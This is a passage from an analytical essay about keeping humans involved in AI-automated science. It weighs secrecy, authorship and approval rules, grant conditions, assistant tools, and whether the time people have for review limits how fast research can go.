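Whether she is right depends on how soon an adversary would make the discovery without help. Suppose a country needs two years to replace its encryption after the first warning, and a hostile state would take five years to develop an attack by itself. If an American company finishes developing the attack and spies steal it one year after the warning, the hostile state has a year to use it. The country would have been safer if the company had stopped once it knew enough to give the warning. But if the hostile state is only six months from finding the attack, stopping would hardly protect anyone, and defenders would lose the chance to learn which systems to repair first.

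The two companies' separate discoveries are some evidence for Goldwasser's view, since a third laboratory could presumably make them too. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two companies use such similar methods. Secrecy can slow a field considerably. Sandberg describes a 1952 American law that lets the government keep patents secret for national security. It seems to have kept inventions out of public view, and people built less on them even after the government lifted the secrecy. But an American patent law can't stop mathematicians in other countries from having the same ideas.

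This is also an unusually easy case for restraint. Companies can't openly sell broken codes, which would also harm their own systems. Only a few companies had to cooperate with one government, which has other ways to put pressure on them. Giving up automated drug research would mean losing far more and would prevent no comparable disaster. The arrangement the New York Times described also would not have given any work back to people, because a smaller team would have continued the research, presumably with the same AI.

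### Rules within science

Universities, journals and funders can address people's role in research more directly. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Mathematicians began with the question of credit, which the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of them, reserves for humans. OpenAI instead signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

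Credit matters because jobs and grants depend on it. If a machine could be an author, hiring committees might start to compare young mathematicians with machines. But a person can put her name on a proof she has barely read, so a rule that only people can be authors doesn't ensure that a person did the research. The rule also has little effect on OpenAI, which can publish on its own website and doesn't need academic jobs.

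A rule about roles can ask for more than a name. How much it preserves depends on what a laboratory can get away with.

| Rule | Least a laboratory could do to comply | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Only people may be authors | Put a scientist's name on the machine's paper | Human credit |
| A person must approve every result | Have someone click "approve" | Someone to hold responsible |
| A scientist must choose the questions and defend the results in an interview | Employ one scientist who understands the work | Some human direction and understanding |
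| Part of every grant must pay for training students without AI | Train a few students well | People who can check the machines |

The second rule is popular because it is simple. Kosiba of the NSA told Defense One that as the agency adopts AI, a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" that its use complies with the law. That makes someone answerable if the agency violates surveillance rules, but that person could do the checking without knowing anything about codebreaking.

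People also get around checks they resent. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code locks. The armed forces disliked the locks, and Sandberg reports that they may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A laboratory that regards human approval as a nuisance will probably find a way around it too.

An interview is harder to fake. A funder could pick one grant in ten at random and ask the scientist to explain, without AI, why she trusted the main result and what would have changed her mind. If a laboratory could save $200,000 by leaving her out, the penalty for failing the interview would have to exceed $2 million to deter it, because the chance of being checked is only one in ten. Losing the right to apply for grants could easily cost a large laboratory that much.

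Funders have this power only over people who need their money. Some American states took over the funding of embryo research from Congress, partly to keep scientists from moving abroad. But controlling payments can still shape a field. In 2006 the United States banned banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. According to Sandberg, people could get around the law, but it prevented a large online gambling market aimed at Americans from developing.

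Conditions on grants could keep people doing research in archaeology or ecology, even if automated laboratories existed elsewhere, because public money pays for much of the work and companies have little reason to take over. The same conditions would have almost no effect on AI research, where companies spend their own money.

### Building assistants first

Instead of restricting automation, governments and inventors could try to develop safer technologies before, or in place of, riskier ones. This is called differential technology development. Sandberg gives post-quantum encryption as a clear example, because cryptographers developed it before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to make it necessary. The weaknesses that AI found in 2026 don't affect the new standards, so encryption designed to resist quantum computers turned out to be useful against AI too.

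Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, and others shield people from it, as seat belts do. A substitute does the same job with less risk. AI that helps scientists would be a substitute for AI that replaces them. Togelius wants research on such tools, and Drago has made the most detailed case that they could compete.

Drago compares alternative tools to renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but people who worried about pollution and climate change invested in it anyway, and governments subsidised it until it could survive without help. It now competes with fossil fuels. Meanwhile, he adds, the fossil fuel industry paid experts to insist that this could never happen.

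Solar panels became cheap because manufacturers learned from making them. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, if a technology starts out four times as expensive as its rival, somebody has to pay the difference until the total shipped has doubled a little over six times, to about 74 times the original total.

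This calculation assumes that the rival's price stays the same. If the rival also gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, and doubles just as often, the newcomer will still be four times as expensive after a hundred years. Coal power was an old technology with little room left to improve, but autonomous AI is improving very fast. Better solar panels also didn't make coal plants more efficient, whereas assistants and autonomous agents run on the same models. When a company improves the model behind a chemist's assistant, it usually improves the agent that could replace her.

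Sandberg himself warns that this strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. It works best when a technology acts directly on a known problem and researchers already have something to improve.

Drago recommends powerful narrow AI such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold can save a biologist months of work, but it can't decide which protein matters or write the paper. A laboratory with a hundred such tools would still need someone to choose among them. But a general agent could learn to use the same tools, so narrow AI preserves the biologist's role only until someone has a general agent that chooses as well as she does.

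He also expects demand to help. People who want to stay employable far outnumber the companies looking to replace them, so makers of assistants could find customers quickly and learn from them. This is less promising in science, because scientists are a small market and mostly spend other people's money. Drago wrote in 2025, when some people still dismissed AI agents as "slop". A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received, so assistants have less time to get established than he hoped.

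He admits the time may be short, because people can pay for assistants while they still earn wages, but if machines replace enough of them, the assistants may lose their customers and become too expensive to develop. He also points out that AI companies still depend on a few talented people; Meta reportedly offered one researcher about $1.5 billion. If some of those people worked on assistants instead, they could change what gets built.

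A single country can pay for a new tool without everyone's agreement, whereas a ban can fail because one country refuses to join. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of supporting a good project, and decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Governments also find it easier to offer researchers money than to take it away.

Some of Drago's other suggestions would make restrictions harder to enforce. He wants many small groups to run cheap models on their own machines, and to train them across many sites, so that a few companies don't control everything. Inspectors lose track of computing power when it is spread out this way. A government would have to decide whether it feared concentrated power more than automation it couldn't monitor.

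### Whether human time becomes the bottleneck

Barnett and colleagues think the choice between AI assistants and autonomous agents is a false one. They agree that AI will assist people at first, while its abilities are limited. But an assistant can do only as much as its user has time for, so they expect autonomous agents to outcompete assistants eventually, however good the assistants become.

People's time is running short in AI research. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but reading their work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour an agent had worked. If use grew tenfold again, she would have about one minute, which is enough to skim the work but not to check it properly.

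By contrast, human review need not slow a chemistry laboratory much. The A-Lab in California tried about 21 recipes a day. A chemist who spent ten minutes reviewing each would need three and a half hours. She could review each batch while the next one was heating, so the furnaces wouldn't sit idle. Removing people gains little speed when research is limited by the wait for furnaces or patients rather than by people's time.

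Better assistants can also reduce the time each decision takes. Suppose five scientists have 10,000 working hours a year between them, and their machines can run a million computer experiments in that time. If the scientists have to approve every experiment, they have 36 seconds for each. If they instead choose 100 lines of research and leave the details to the machines, they have 100 hours for each line. They could use that time to read the best results closely and drop the lines that aren't producing useful results.

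Human time is a serious bottleneck only if people insist on doing or checking everything themselves. Barnett and colleagues would reply that even 100 hours of human time is wasted if a machine can choose better lines of research in a second. They would be right if the machine did choose better, but then scientists would be holding research back through poor judgment rather than lack of time. An assistant could solve that problem only if it made the scientists' judgment better than the machine's alone.

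Saving human time in this way also means a field needs fewer people. Five scientists directing a million experiments might do work that once employed five hundred. Research would still be weakly automated, because it would suffer if the five left, but most of the people who had hoped to do it would have no part in it. A society that wanted all five hundred to keep doing useful research would have to find them questions the five had no time for, and pay for the work.
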